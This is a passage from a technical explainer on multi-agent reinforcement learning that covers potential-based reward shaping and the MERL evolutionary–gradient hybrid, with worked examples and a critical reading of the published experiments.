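The agents in the last row got 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for mismatching there. With the original −10, mismatching gave them a total of 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for playing safe, so the bonus made the worst outcome the most rewarding. The badly chosen potential could not change which outcome was best, but it still led the agents to settle on the safe choice instead. They settled after 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping, so a quick and stable result doesn't show that a potential is well chosen.

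### Adding a potential to difference rewards

Potential-based difference rewards, which Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues introduced in 2014, add a potential to each agent's difference reward so that feedback arrives before the end of the episode. The simplest combination is

$$r_i^t = D_i^t + \gamma\,\Phi_i(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_i(s_t)$$

where the difference reward $D_i^t$ is zero until the last step.

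This combination keeps the equilibria of the original team game, because a change by one agent shifts $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount and the potential adds only a constant. These include bad equilibria, such as the one where every rover stays away from a point that needs three rovers. Only the temporary effect of the potential can get the team out of them.

### Potentials that change during training

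A designer may want to revise the potential as the team learns, for example because a program is estimating it from experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the potential also takes the time of the visit into account:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here $t$ is the time when the agent arrived at $s$, and $t'$ is the time when it arrived at $s'$. The agent then gains the same number on arriving at a state as it gives back on leaving, so the terms cancel as before. A designer could therefore fade out a dense reward safely by writing it as a potential and shrinking the potential.

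An agent can settle on a policy while its rewards are still changing, although many people had assumed otherwise. Devlin and Kudenko tested this by giving an agent in a maze a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step. It still learned the shortest route, which was 41 steps long, but more slowly than without shaping.

They also used random potentials in a version of the two-agent game where the safe reward was only 5. Without shaping, the agents learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they learned it more often, even when the potentials were higher for mismatching, and they never settled on mismatching. Random potentials contain no information about the game, so the improvement must have come from changed exploration. So if a team does better with a hand-written potential, it makes sense to test a random one too before crediting the designer's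 knowledge.

Replay buffers can break the guarantee. Suppose a rover moves from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 3, and the designer later doubles all potentials. With no discounting, the original extra reward was 3 − 2 = 1. If the learner updates only the arrival potential in the stored record, it computes 6 − 2 = 4, and the terms no longer cancel over the episode. Bahrpeyma recommends distinguishing this error from recomputing both potentials, which gives 6 − 4 = 2. Recomputing both is valid shaping for the current potential, but each revision slightly changes the learner's problem.

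The table summarises the conditions in Bahrpeyma's survey.

| Potential | Conditions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one agent | Bounded in tasks that never end; zero when an episode ends | The set of best policies |
| Changing, one agent | The same, and each state's potential must be the one in force when the agent was there | The order of policies from a given start |
| Fixed or changing, several agents | The same conditions for every shaped agent | The Nash equilibria |
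| Depends on the learner's own estimates | The analysis has to treat those estimates as part of the state | No guarantee for the original task follows automatically |

These results describe the task, not how well any particular algorithm will learn it, and they don't cover how neural networks or replay buffers affect training. Published guarantees can also be wrong. Bahrpeyma lists dynamic potential-based advice, a 2015 method, as having no surviving guarantee because researchers later found an error in its original claim.

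### A potential for finishing one's own task

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) used shaping in a setting where the team's objective splits into individual tasks. The agents move around a grid with numbered tokens and locked doors. Each agent gets its own task, such as "reach token 6 and then token 8", and the team receives a reward of 1 only when all the tasks are complete. A door opens only while an agent stands on its button, so agents often have to help each other.

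The method represents each task as a finite automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. When an agent reaches a token, the automaton shrinks to whatever is left of the task. All agents can see everyone's remaining tasks. Agent $i$'s potential is

$$\Phi_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if agent } i \text{ has completed its own task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so each agent gets a reward when it finishes, without waiting for its teammates. IPPO trains the policies.

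The experiments tested every combination of shaping, automata that track progress, and a network trained in advance to convert automata into numbers. They used two layouts for two agents and two for four, with five random seeds each. Without shaping, no team got past poor solutions. In the two-agent layouts, teams that had to remember their progress instead of seeing it in the automata succeeded at most half the time.

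Shaping was not enough on its own for larger teams. In the layouts with buttons, two-agent teams with shaping and progress tracking completed 86% of tasks like those they had trained on, and 82% when they also used the pre-trained network. Four-agent teams completed 57% without the network and 74% with it. The two-agent teams with the network dropped to 52% on automata with up to ten stages, twice the maximum in training. These percentages are for shaped teams only, so they don't measure how much shaping contributed.

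The agents also learned to cooperate in ways that the potential didn't reward directly. Two agents heading for the same room held the door for each other, and an agent with no task of its own pressed a button so that its teammate could take a shorter route.

This potential can change which policy is best because it stays at 1 after an agent has finished its task, even when the episode ends. With no discounting, the agent earns 1 extra for every episode in which it completes its own task, so it maximises the team's chance of success plus its own. Suppose one plan completes the agent's task every time but the team's only 50% of the time, and another completes both 70% of the time. The first plan scores 1.5 and the second 1.4, so the agent prefers the one that's worse for the team. Yalcinkaya and colleagues rely on Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 theorem, but its proof is for sequences that never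 end. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode would fix the problem.

The study also doesn't compare the potential with a one-off bonus for finishing a task. It assumes agents can see the whole grid, which rovers with short-range sensors can't do.

### Finding a useful potential

The guarantee limits the harm a bad potential can do, but it doesn't help the designer find a good one. The ideal $\Phi(s)$ is the highest return that an agent can get from state $s$. The best action in every state would then have a shaped value of zero and all worse actions a negative one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. But a designer who could write down that function would already have solved the task. In a team, the function also depends on what the teammates do.

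Designers therefore use approximations. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested three schemes that encouraged players in a simulated football exercise to keep a minimum distance from teammates or take on specific roles. Devlin and Kudenko's *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* derived potentials from planning knowledge about what each action requires and achieves. Other theorems allow different kinds of reward. For example, Abboud and Gal (2026) prove one in *ARMS* for rewards that rank episodes in the same order as the original reward.

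When a point needs three rovers, a distance potential leads rovers to points but gives them no reason to choose the same one. A better potential would be the largest number of rovers at any one point, capped at three and divided by three. The first rover to arrive would earn the team 1/3, and a second and third at the same point would each add 1/3. This would give feedback before the first success, as D++ does, but without changing the equilibria. But the designer has to know how many rovers the point needs.

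The designer also has to choose the scale of the potential. Multiplying the potential by 10 doesn't change the equilibria, but it does change how the agents explore, and this can determine which equilibrium a team reaches.

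## Optimising the two rewards separately: the MERL algorithm

Potential-based shaping adds an extra reward to the original one and trains a single learner on the sum. In MERL, a policy gradient learner maximises only the agent-specific rewards, while an evolutionary algorithm selects teams using only the team reward. The two run side by side and exchange policies and data. MERL takes this exchange from an earlier method for single agents.

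### The single-agent predecessor

*Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka and Tumer, 2018) introduced Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (ERL). ERL evolves a population of ten policy networks and trains one more policy with DDPG, the policy gradient method on which TD3 is based. Both parts use the same reward. DDPG learns from the reward at each step, and each population member's fitness is its total reward over an episode.

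ERL stores every step taken by every policy in the population in a shared replay buffer. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm uses only each episode's final score. The learner, DDPG, trains on the population's steps as well as its own. The population's data adds variety because its policies differ in their weights, whereas the learner explores by adding noise to its actions. *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likens this data to what a learner would collect by adding noise to its own weights, with evolution guiding the noise.

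Every one to ten generations, depending on the task, ERL also copies the learner's weights into the population, replacing the weakest member. *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (2022) calls this step actor injection. The copy is then subject to selection like any other member.

Khadka and Tumer's first example is a simulated double pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. With a reward at every step, DDPG and ERL both solved the task in under 3,000 episodes, while evolution alone needed about 22,000. In a harder version, the controller got all its reward at the end of the episode, up to 1,000 steps after the actions that earned it. Evolution again needed about 22,000 episodes, because the total reward was the same. DDPG never solved this version, but ERL solved it within 10,000 episodes.

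Khadka and Tumer attribute this partly to the contents of the buffer. Fitter policies survive and produce more of the data, so the learner trains on situations that tend to lead to high scores. When they removed selection from ERL, its performance fell by about 80% on both tasks they tried.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objected to treating evolution's indifference to the timing of rewards as a strength, since it also means that evolution ignores useful information when it is available. Dense agent-specific rewards provide much of this information, and MERL relies on the gradient learner to use it.

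### A whole team in one network

MERL makes two main changes to ERL. The learner and the population now have different rewards, and each member of the population is a whole team.

A team is a single neural network. All the agents share its lower layers, called the trunk, and each agent has its own output, called a head. For example, rover 3's observation goes through the trunk, and only the output of head 3 moves rover 3. The rovers can therefore share what they have learned about reading their sensors and still behave differently. Each rover still acts only on its own observations.

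Khadka and colleagues gave the networks two hidden layers of 100 units. If a rover's only inputs are the two readings from each of its 36 sensor slices, the network has about 17,000 weights, not counting the heads. The first population consists of ten teams with random weights, and the learner has an eleventh network of the same shape.

### One generation in order

With the settings for the rover task, a generation goes as follows:

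1. Each of the ten teams plays ten episodes without noise. Its fitness is its average team reward.
2. The learner's team plays 50 episodes with random noise in its actions.
3. MERL stores every step from all these episodes in replay buffers, with a separate buffer for each agent position.
4. The four teams with the highest fitness become elites and survive unchanged.
5. Tournaments, crossover and mutation produce six more teams.
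6. The learner draws records from the buffers and updates its critics and its policy, using only the agent-specific rewards.
7. MERL copies the learner's network over the weakest team in the population.

The paper's pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. It assigns the noisy episodes to the teams in the population, whereas the text assigns them to the learner. It also overwrites the fitness after each episode and then divides by ten, so a literal implementation would score each team by its last episode only. Khadka and colleagues presumably meant to average all ten.

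Suppose there are four points of interest, so a team can observe up to 40 over its ten episodes. The table shows what happens to ten invented scores during selection.

| Team | Points observed, out of 40 | Fitness | Tournaments won | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.200 | 1 | Elite, and a copy joins the new teams |
| 2 | 6 | 0.150 | 2 | Elite, and a copy joins the new teams |
| 3 | 5 | 0.125 | 0 | Elite |
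| 4 | 4 | 0.100 | 0 | Elite |
| 5 | 3 | 0.075 | 2 | A copy joins the new teams |
| 6 | 2 | 0.050 | 0 | Dropped |
| 7 | 1 | 0.025 | 1 | A copy joins the new teams |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dropped |

Six places are open, so there are six tournaments. Each draws three teams at random from all ten, including the elites, and the fittest of the three wins. In this example, team 7 wins a tournament against teams 8 and 10. Team 6 is fitter than team 7 but drops out because it meets the even fitter team 2 in both of its tournaments. This randomness keeps some variety in the population.

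Teams 2 and 5 each won twice, but MERL removes duplicates, so only four different winners remain for the six places. Crossover fills each of the other two places by combining a random elite with a random tournament winner, taking the weights up to some position from one parent and the rest from the other. In this example, it combines elite 3 with winner 5, and elite 1 with winner 7.

Each of the six new teams then has a 90% chance of mutation, which changes about a tenth of its weights, or roughly 1,700 in a rover network. Most of these get random noise of about 10% of their size. About one in 20 gets much larger noise, and about one in 20 gets a completely new random value. (The pseudocode for MERL has no mutation step, but the text describes one and the settings are the same as in ERL.)

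Finally, the learner's network replaces the weakest team. The six new teams haven't played yet, so the implementer has to decide what "weakest" means. One simple choice is to replace the descendant of the lowest-scoring parent, in this case the copy of team 7. The next generation then consists of four elites, five new teams and one migrant.

If the migrant observes seven points in the next generation while the elites score about the same as before, it ranks second and becomes an elite. Its weights can then spread through tournaments and crossover.

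### Training on agent-specific rewards alone

The buffer for rover 3 holds rover 3's experience from every team, including the learner's. The records include the agent-specific reward but not the team reward. Khadka and colleagues keep the buffers separate so that the agents stay different from one another.

Each generation of the rover task runs 100 episodes to measure fitness and 50 for the learner. If each episode lasts 50 steps, every buffer gets 7,500 new records per generation, two thirds of them from the population. Each buffer holds 100,000 records, so it would keep about 13 generations of experience. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out the same issue with ERL, that a larger population replaces old data faster.

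The learner uses TD3. For a record $(o_i, a_i, r_i, o_i')$ from agent $i$'s buffer, the critic's target is

$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} \bar{Q}_j(o_i', \tilde{a}), \qquad \tilde{a} = \bar{\pi}_i(o_i') + \epsilon$$

where $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s head of the learner's network, and a bar marks a slowly changing copy of a network. The noise $\epsilon$ is random but never larger than 0.5 in either direction, which makes the target depend less on one exact action. The critics change their weights to reduce the squared difference between $y$ and their own estimates.

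Suppose a rover starts 5 units from the nearest point and drives to 4 units from it, so its reward is −4. The two critics estimate its future return at −4.2 and −4.4. With the discount factor of 0.5 that MERL used on the rover task, the target is −4 + 0.5 × (−4.4) = −6.2. The team reward doesn't appear in this calculation.

The learner then changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J_i \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum \nabla_a Q(o_i, a)\Big|_{a=\pi_i(o_i)} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_i(o_i)$$

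averaged over a batch of $B$ records, 512 in the rover task. The first factor is how the critic's rating would change with a slightly different action. The second is how the action would change with slightly different weights. Together they show which changes to the weights would lead to actions that the critic rates more highly. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) notes that TD3 uses only one of the two critics for this step.

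TD3 also updates the policy less often than the critics, once for every two critic updates in MERL. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, recommends this delay because it reduces the error in each policy update.

All the agents share the pair of critics, which take only one agent's observation and action as input at a time. This is simpler than MADDPG's central critic. It suits a distance reward, since a rover's distance to the nearest point doesn't depend on where its teammates are, but it would be less suitable for a reward for staying in formation.

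### Why migration can help

The population is bad at learning to drive because it gets only one score per team. The learner can pick up this skill even if no team ever observes a point, and migration passes it to the population. *Teaching Robots Teamwork with MERL*, a blog post by MaryT_Intel, describes the learner's agents as "building blocks" for the evolutionary search.

A simple calculation shows how much this could improve the chance of a first success. Suppose that there are four points and exactly $n$ rovers, and that all $n$ have to meet at a point. The rovers can now drive, and each of them reliably reaches one of the four points, chosen at random. The chance that they all reach the same one is

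$$P(\text{any reward}) = 4 \times 0.25^n$$

This is 1 in 16 for three rovers and about 1 in 4,000 for seven. The untrained rovers in the earlier calculation reached any given point only 5% of the time, so their chances were 1 in 2,000 and about 1 in 320 million. Each rover is now five times as likely to reach a given point, which raises the chance of a meeting by a factor of $5^n$. Learning to drive therefore helps most when the coupling requirement is high, even though it doesn't teach the rovers anything about meeting.

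A migrant team of three such rovers has a 48% chance of at least one success in its ten fitness episodes. A migrant team of seven would take about 400 generations on average to succeed once. If all ten teams had learned the skill, the first success would take about 41 generations, compared with around 3 million for an untrained population.

Spare rovers make a meeting even more likely. When there are six trained rovers and three are required, the chance that at least three end up at the same point is 65%.

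The distance reward sends each rover to its nearest point, so the choice of points isn't random. Rovers that start close together may all pick the same point, while others may start so far apart that they never meet, however well they drive. The population still needs mutation and crossover to produce teams that choose differently.

In the two-rover example, the learner's team sends both rovers to P2, which scores 50%. The rovers can already drive, so evolution only has to change where rover 1 goes. A team in which rover 1 drives to P1 instead scores 100%, and selection will favour such a team once it appears. Khadka and colleagues found that MERL solved the task, while evolution on its own settled on the greedy plan because it was much more likely to find that plan by chance.

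Migration can also get a population out of a poor solution. In two simulated walking tasks, the agent gets a small reward at every step for not falling over, and evolution alone settled on standing still. ERL also stood still at first but eventually learned to walk, which Khadka and Tumer credit to its gradient learner.

### How much protection selection gives

The agent-specific reward may be badly aligned with the team reward. Khadka and colleagues claim that migration "guarantees protection against destructive interference" between the two. They say evolution keeps a migrant's descendants only if they perform well, whether or not the rewards are aligned.

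MERL can be expected to give some protection against a bad agent-specific reward, because that reward changes only the learner's network. With a mixed reward, it changes the same weights that are trained on the team reward. In MERL, a bad migrant takes one of the ten places, scores poorly and usually disappears after one generation, while the elites keep their weights. If there are no ties, the lowest-ranked team survives only if one of the six tournaments draws it three times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.6%. A team that ranks fifth has a 44% chance of surviving, and the top four always survive.

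In ERL, this selection filter discarded the learner's policy 76% of the time on Swimmer, a task where gradient methods struggle, but only about 2% of the time on Half-Cheetah, where the learner did well. Gradient learners can still get stuck on Half-Cheetah. Leaning forward makes the simulated animal run faster, so the gradient pushes it further forward until it falls over, and it often can't recover. Khadka and Tumer report that selecting against such policies in the population avoided this problem.

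However, both halves of ERL optimise the same reward, so the data that good policies add to the buffer can help the learner improve at the real task. In MERL, the learner optimises a different reward from evolution. If all its migrants are useless, MERL becomes an evolutionary algorithm with fewer episodes. In the rover task, the migrant's 10 fitness episodes and the learner's 50 would be wasted, which is 40% of the 150 episodes in each generation. In the other tasks, the learner runs only 10 episodes, so the waste would be about 18%. Something close to this happened in keep-away, where evolution discarded almost every migrant.

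The protection also depends on how well MERL measures fitness. Suppose one team meets at a point in 20% of its episodes, and a migrant does so by luck in one of every 16. The table shows how often each gets the higher score.

| Episodes per team | Better team scores higher | Tie | Migrant scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 19% | 9% |

A team survives if it finishes in the top four or wins a tournament, so losing a single comparison to a worse team doesn't eliminate it. But in the pseudocode all teams, including elites, get a new score in every generation. A good team can therefore lose its place after one unlucky set of episodes.

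This is a bigger problem when successes are rare. Suppose a team of seven rovers has learned to meet 1% of the time, about 40 times as often as trained rovers that choose at random. If its fitness is measured over ten episodes, it will still score zero 90% of the time. It then ties with teams that never meet, so selection can't favour it over them. With 100 episodes per team, the chance of seeing at least one success rises to 63%, but each fitness score needs ten times as much simulation.

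Even accurate fitness scores protect only against migrants that are worse than the current teams, not against a migrant that is better now but hard to improve. In the earlier game with two rovers, meeting at the far point was worth 10 and meeting at the near point was worth 6. A migrant team that always meets at the near point scores 6, while a team that meets at the far point 30% of the time and otherwise fails averages 3, so selection favours the migrant. If one of the migrant's rovers then switches to the far point, the score falls to zero. Because MERL evolves whole teams, a mutation can change both rovers at once, which would be difficult with separate learners, but this is less likely than a change to only one rover.

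Frequent migration could make this worse. The learner's network changes only a little between generations, so it keeps sending similar teams. If each team ranks in the top four, they could fill all the elite places within four generations, and every crossover uses an elite as a parent. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for a test of this kind of case in ERL, with a gradient that leads in the wrong direction, to see whether selection would consistently reject the learner's policy until it was close to the best one.

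The effect of a bad migrant also depends on the type of evolutionary algorithm. MERL's population consists of separate teams, so a bad migrant affects the others only if it survives. Evolution strategies, another common type, usually generate the population from a single distribution over the weights. The same reviewer noted that a gradient-trained policy may not fit this distribution. *Genetic Drift Regularization* (2024) deals with preventing injected policies from breaking such algorithms.

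### Coordination without a gradient

Another limitation is that the learner never receives the team reward. When three rovers meet and observe a point, their buffers record only how close each of them was to it, so the learner cannot distinguish this from three separate visits.

The team reward influences the learner indirectly, because successful teams survive and add more data to the buffers. If these teams tend to gather at a certain point, the learner trains on more examples of driving there. However, it still evaluates each action by the agent-specific reward, so the extra data can improve its driving but can't teach it to pass an empty point in order to join two waiting teammates.

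Selection and random variation must therefore produce all the coordination that the agent-specific reward doesn't teach, and this is slow. *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such hybrids, reports that evolutionary methods often need 100 to 1,000 times as many samples as reinforcement learning. Migration reduces the problem by supplying the basic skills, but the remaining search may still be hard if many agents have to change their behaviour together.

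The learner also never receives a copy of the champion, the fittest team in the population. Even if teams in the population evolve to meet, the next migrant from the learner will still drive as before, and no gradient will improve the timing of the meetings. Evolution must also change the choice of point without damaging the driving skills, since both depend on the same trunk. Li and colleagues describe forgetting as a known problem of ERL's crossover and mutation, and later methods changed these operators to reduce it.

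### What the designer still has to set

MERL removes the weight between the two rewards, which was the hardest setting to transfer from one map to another. Tournament selection and elitism depend only on the order of the fitness scores, so a team reward of 0.25 per point has the same effect on them as a reward of 25. Multiplying the agent-specific reward by ten doesn't change this order either, though it may affect how well the critics learn.

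Somebody still has to write the agent-specific reward, which doesn't have to be fully aligned with the team reward but does have to teach a skill the team can use. The distance reward sends rover 1 to the wrong point, but it's still useful in MERL because it teaches the rover to drive. A reward for speed alone might produce fast rovers that never stop at a point. The alignment test described earlier can find disagreements between the two rewards in advance, but for MERL it matters more whether teams with the skill succeed more often than teams without it.

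MERL also has many settings of its own. The table shows most of the settings Khadka and colleagues list for the rover task and their three other tasks.

| Setting | Rover task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in the population | 10 | 10 |
| Elites | 4 | 4 |
| Episodes per fitness score | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a new team mutates | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of weights changed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learner's episodes per generation | 50 | 10 |
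| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Replay buffer size | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Batch size | 512 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate of the critics | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Update rate of the slow copies | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The evolutionary settings are the same in both columns, which suggests they don't need much adjustment between tasks. In ERL, by contrast, the share of elites and the number of episodes per score varied by task. The gradient learner's settings differ between the columns. For the other tasks, Khadka and colleagues took most settings from earlier work on MADDPG so the comparison would match the original experiments.

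The mutation settings may also be important, though they take up only a few rows. A NeurIPS reviewer who looked at ERL's code called the mutation process "really messy" and said it deserved more attention, since evolution is supposed to account for half of the method's success.

The settings leave out some choices, including the number of updates per generation. The pseudocode shows one batch per agent in each generation. In the rover task, each update moves the slow copies of the networks a fraction of 0.00001 towards the current ones, so closing half of a fixed gap would take about 69,000 updates. At the pseudocode's rate, the copies would hardly move during a normal training run, so the real program presumably makes many more updates, and anyone reproducing the method has to find out how many.

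The migration schedule is another such choice. In the text, migration happens "periodically", but the pseudocode copies the learner into the population in every generation. *Rethinking Population-assisted Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes ERL as doing this only after several iterations. More frequent migration passes on new skills sooner but gives evolution less time to build on the skills already in the population. Khadka and colleagues argue that the amount of information exchanged adjusts by itself, because selection accepts more migrants when they are useful. But they kept each half's share of episodes fixed throughout training and left automatic adjustment to future work.

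## What the MERL experiments show

In a 2020 paper, Khadka and colleagues compared MERL with the methods of that time. MERL did best on most of the tasks, but evolution on its own caught up with it on one and slightly beat it on another. Most of the scores appear only in charts, so the rankings are more reliable than exact margins.

### How the comparison worked

Besides the two-rover example, Khadka and colleagues used four tasks: the rover task, predator-prey, keep-away and Physical Deception. In Physical Deception, several agents try to reach a target among landmarks while a lone adversary looks for it too. The adversary doesn't know which landmark is the target but can learn it from the agents' movements, so the agents do best if they spread out and cover every landmark. Their reward rises as the nearest agent gets closer to the target and falls as the adversary gets closer.

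Khadka and colleagues compared MERL with three main baselines. The first was MERL's own evolutionary half running alone, with the team reward as the fitness. The second was MADDPG, and the third was MATD3, a version of MADDPG with the improvements from TD3. They built MATD3 so that MERL would not do better merely because it contained a newer gradient method. On the rover task, they tested both MADDPG and MATD3 with the team reward alone and with a mixed reward.

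The experiments measured the progress of MADDPG and MATD3 by regularly running ten test episodes without noise. For MERL and evolution, the fittest team of each generation played ten new episodes. Its original fitness would overstate how good it is, because the fittest of ten teams owes its rank partly to luck.

The charts count every step that every team in the population takes, so they include all the simulation used by MERL's ten teams and its learner. This is a fair measure if simulation takes most of the computing time. It leaves out the time spent on gradient updates, which evolution alone doesn't need.

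Each method ran five times with different random seeds, and the charts show 95% confidence intervals. With five runs, this interval normally extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the average, so two methods' averages have to be fairly far apart for the difference to be convincing.

### The two-rover task

In the two-rover example, rover 1 has to pass up the nearby point and take the longer trip. Khadka and colleagues tested MERL, evolution alone and two versions of TD3 on this example. TD3 with the team reward alone learned nothing useful, because the reward was too sparse. TD3 with a mixed reward learned to find points and drive to them, but settled on the greedy plan, in which rover 1 takes the nearby point. Evolution alone also settled on the greedy plan, and only MERL found the better one.

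The two greedy outcomes have different causes. Evolution was unlikely to find the better plan by chance. For TD3, the greedy plan may have been the best one under the mixed reward. In the made-up version of this layout, the weight on $G$ had to be above 18 before cooperation earned more reward than the greedy plan. Khadka and colleagues don't state the weight they used here, so the result doesn't show that every weight would have failed.

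### Results on the four larger tasks

The table summarises the rankings. Its last column shows how often the copies of the gradient learner survived selection, compared with chance.

| Task | MERL against evolution alone | MADDPG and MATD3 | Survival of migrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, prey 30% or 100% faster | MERL ahead, evolution catching up slowly | Behind MERL | Above chance throughout |
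| Physical Deception | Same final level, but MERL got there sooner | Declined as the adversary learned | High at first, then falling |
| Keep-away | Evolution slightly ahead | Declined as the adversary learned | Almost none |
| Rover, 1, 3 or 7 rovers needed | MERL ahead | Behind MERL, and much worse beyond 3 | High at first, then falling |

The first three tasks are games against an opponent that DDPG trains during the experiment, which is why some curves fall. In Physical Deception, every method starts with a high score because the adversary has not yet learned to play well. MERL and evolution keep their scores up by learning to deceive it, while MADDPG and MATD3 do not.

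A learning opponent also makes the curves harder to compare, because each method faces a different one. A prey that has trained against good predators is harder to catch, so predator-prey scores could understate MERL's lead. But if the prey trained against MERL's whole population, it may have learned less about any single team than the prey that always faced the same MATD3 team. Testing all the finished teams against the same set of trained opponents would settle this.

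Evolution's lead over MERL in keep-away is small enough that it could be chance. If it is real, a simple explanation is that the gradient methods did badly on this task, so MERL used part of its steps on a gradient learner that could contribute little.

### The rover task in numbers

The rover task is the most relevant of the four to sparse team rewards. MERL scored highest whether a point needed one, three or seven rovers. The other methods got worse as the requirement rose. Khadka and colleagues attribute this purely to harder coordination, arguing that a higher requirement doesn't make a point harder to sense or drive to. Part of that difficulty is that a team of fixed size has fewer spare rovers when each point needs seven.

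An appendix gives exact scores for a requirement of three, where 1 means that the team observed every point.

| Method | Teams or samples per generation | Total steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERL | 10 | 2 million | 0.48 |
| Evolutionary algorithm, best size tried | 100 | 100 million | 0.3 |
| Evolution strategies, best size tried | 100 | 100 million | 0.1 |

Ten teams is a very small population for an evolutionary algorithm, but Khadka and colleagues tried sizes from 10 to 1,000 in these runs, and even the best one did worse than MERL despite using 50 times as many steps. If each team played ten episodes per generation, as in MERL, the population of 100 also had 7.5 times as many generations and tested 75 times as many teams. For evolution strategies, they varied both the population size and the amount of random noise, with little improvement.

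This is the most convincing evidence in the paper. The gradient learner affects the population only through migration, so comparing MERL with evolution alone tests whether migration helps, and on this task it clearly did.

With a score of 0.48, an average MERL team still missed about half the points. Khadka and colleagues also show the paths of one trained team that did better. Two groups of three rovers formed at the start, headed for different points and observed three of the four. MADDPG's rovers, trained on the mixed reward, had learned to drive but observed no points.

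It is more surprising that MERL learned with a requirement of seven, because seven rovers that each pick one of four points at random all meet only once in about 4,000 episodes. A meeting would be more likely if the team had spare rovers or if the learner tended to send rovers to the same point. The text doesn't give the team's size, so it's hard to tell how much of the coordination evolution had to discover.

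### What the weight sweep can show

MATD3 made no progress on the rover task with any of the weights that Khadka and colleagues tried on the team reward. They blame the fixed weight, because the balance the team needs between team and individual rewards changes during training.

The sweep fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. If the team never observed a point, the team reward was always zero, so changing its weight did not change the objective. The sweep would then show that MATD3 never found the team reward, not that every balance between the two rewards was bad.

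Counting the episodes with a non-zero team reward in each run would distinguish the two explanations. If the count was zero, no weight could have helped. If the team scored occasionally but didn't improve, the problem would be the weight or the learner. Khadka and colleagues could also have tested their own explanation by changing the weight during training, for example by phasing out the distance reward. They cite a method that adjusts the weights automatically as closely related work, but did not compare against it.

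They say they chose the weight of 10 for the main comparison from this grid search, but every weight in the search failed, so the results couldn't identify the best one. The baselines with a mixed reward therefore used a weight that nobody had shown to work.

### How often migrants survived

Khadka and colleagues recorded whether evolution kept the learner's network each time it entered the population. They compared its survival rate with that expected for a team whose rank is random. Such a team has a 40% chance of being one of the four elites among ten and a further 7% chance of surviving only through a tournament, for a total of 47%.

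The exact figure depends on tournament size. Six tournaments of three teams would give about 0.51, while six of four teams would give 0.47, so a rate only a few points from the line is weak evidence.

The line marks how often an average member of the current population would survive. A network with random weights would almost always rank near the bottom and survive much less often, so a migrant can fall below 0.47 and still have learned something.

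In predator-prey, migrants stayed above the line throughout training. This makes sense because the prey keeps changing, and a gradient learner can adapt quickly. In keep-away, evolution discarded almost all migrants. In Physical Deception and the rover task, migrants survived often at first and less often later.

We would expect the decline in the rover task if migration mainly teaches rovers to drive, because another copy of a team that only drives adds little once the population can drive. The learner still uses a third of the episodes in every generation, so a designer might save many steps by running it less often later on.

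It also raises the question of whether the two halves need to run side by side. A designer could first train rovers on the distance reward, fill the population with slightly different copies of them, and then evolve them on the team reward alone. Khadka and colleagues didn't test this simpler procedure, but if most of the benefit comes early, it might do about as well on the rover task. It would probably do worse in predator-prey, where migrants remained useful.

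Survival is also only an indirect measure of benefit, because a migrant can stay in the population for a generation without passing any weights to the eventual best team. *ERL-Re$^2$* (2022), which studies a later single-agent hybrid, reports separately how often the learner's policy becomes an elite and how often evolution discards it. The two rates are more informative than a single one because elites survive unchanged and become parents in crossover. In this hybrid, the learner's policy became an elite more often, and evolution discarded it less often, than in two earlier hybrids with the same gradient method.

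### Did splitting the rewards make the difference?

MERL differs from MATD3 with a mixed reward in two main ways. It adds a population of teams and gives the two rewards to separate optimisers. Khadka and colleagues attribute MERL's better results to the separate optimisers, but their experiments change both things at once. To isolate the effect of separating the rewards, they would have needed to test a hybrid with the same population and migration whose learner trains on a mixed reward. If that hybrid did as well as MERL, the improvement would be due to the population.

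The gradient learners also differ, as MERL's critic takes one agent's observation and action, while MATD3's takes the whole team's. A closer comparison would use MERL's own TD3 learner with a mixed reward, but Khadka and colleagues report that only for the two-rover example. They also don't report scores for a gradient learner trained on the agent-specific reward alone. Those scores would show how much of the team task agents can do when they have only learned to drive well.

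Two of the four tasks provide little evidence about misaligned rewards. In keep-away, the team reward is the sum of the agents' own rewards, so an agent that gets closer to the target usually helps the team. Physical Deception seems to have a similar structure, because its team reward adds up the agents' rewards over the episode. These tasks test how well each method performs against a learning adversary.

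Predator-prey is a better test of the split. A predator's own reward depends on its distance from the prey, while the team's reward depends on how often the predators touch the prey. A predator that stays far from the prey to block an escape route can therefore help the team while lowering its own reward. The two rewards still partly agree, because a predator has to be close to the prey to touch it. They conflict much more in the rover task, where a rover can be right next to a point and earn the team nothing.

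### Unequal settings on the rover task

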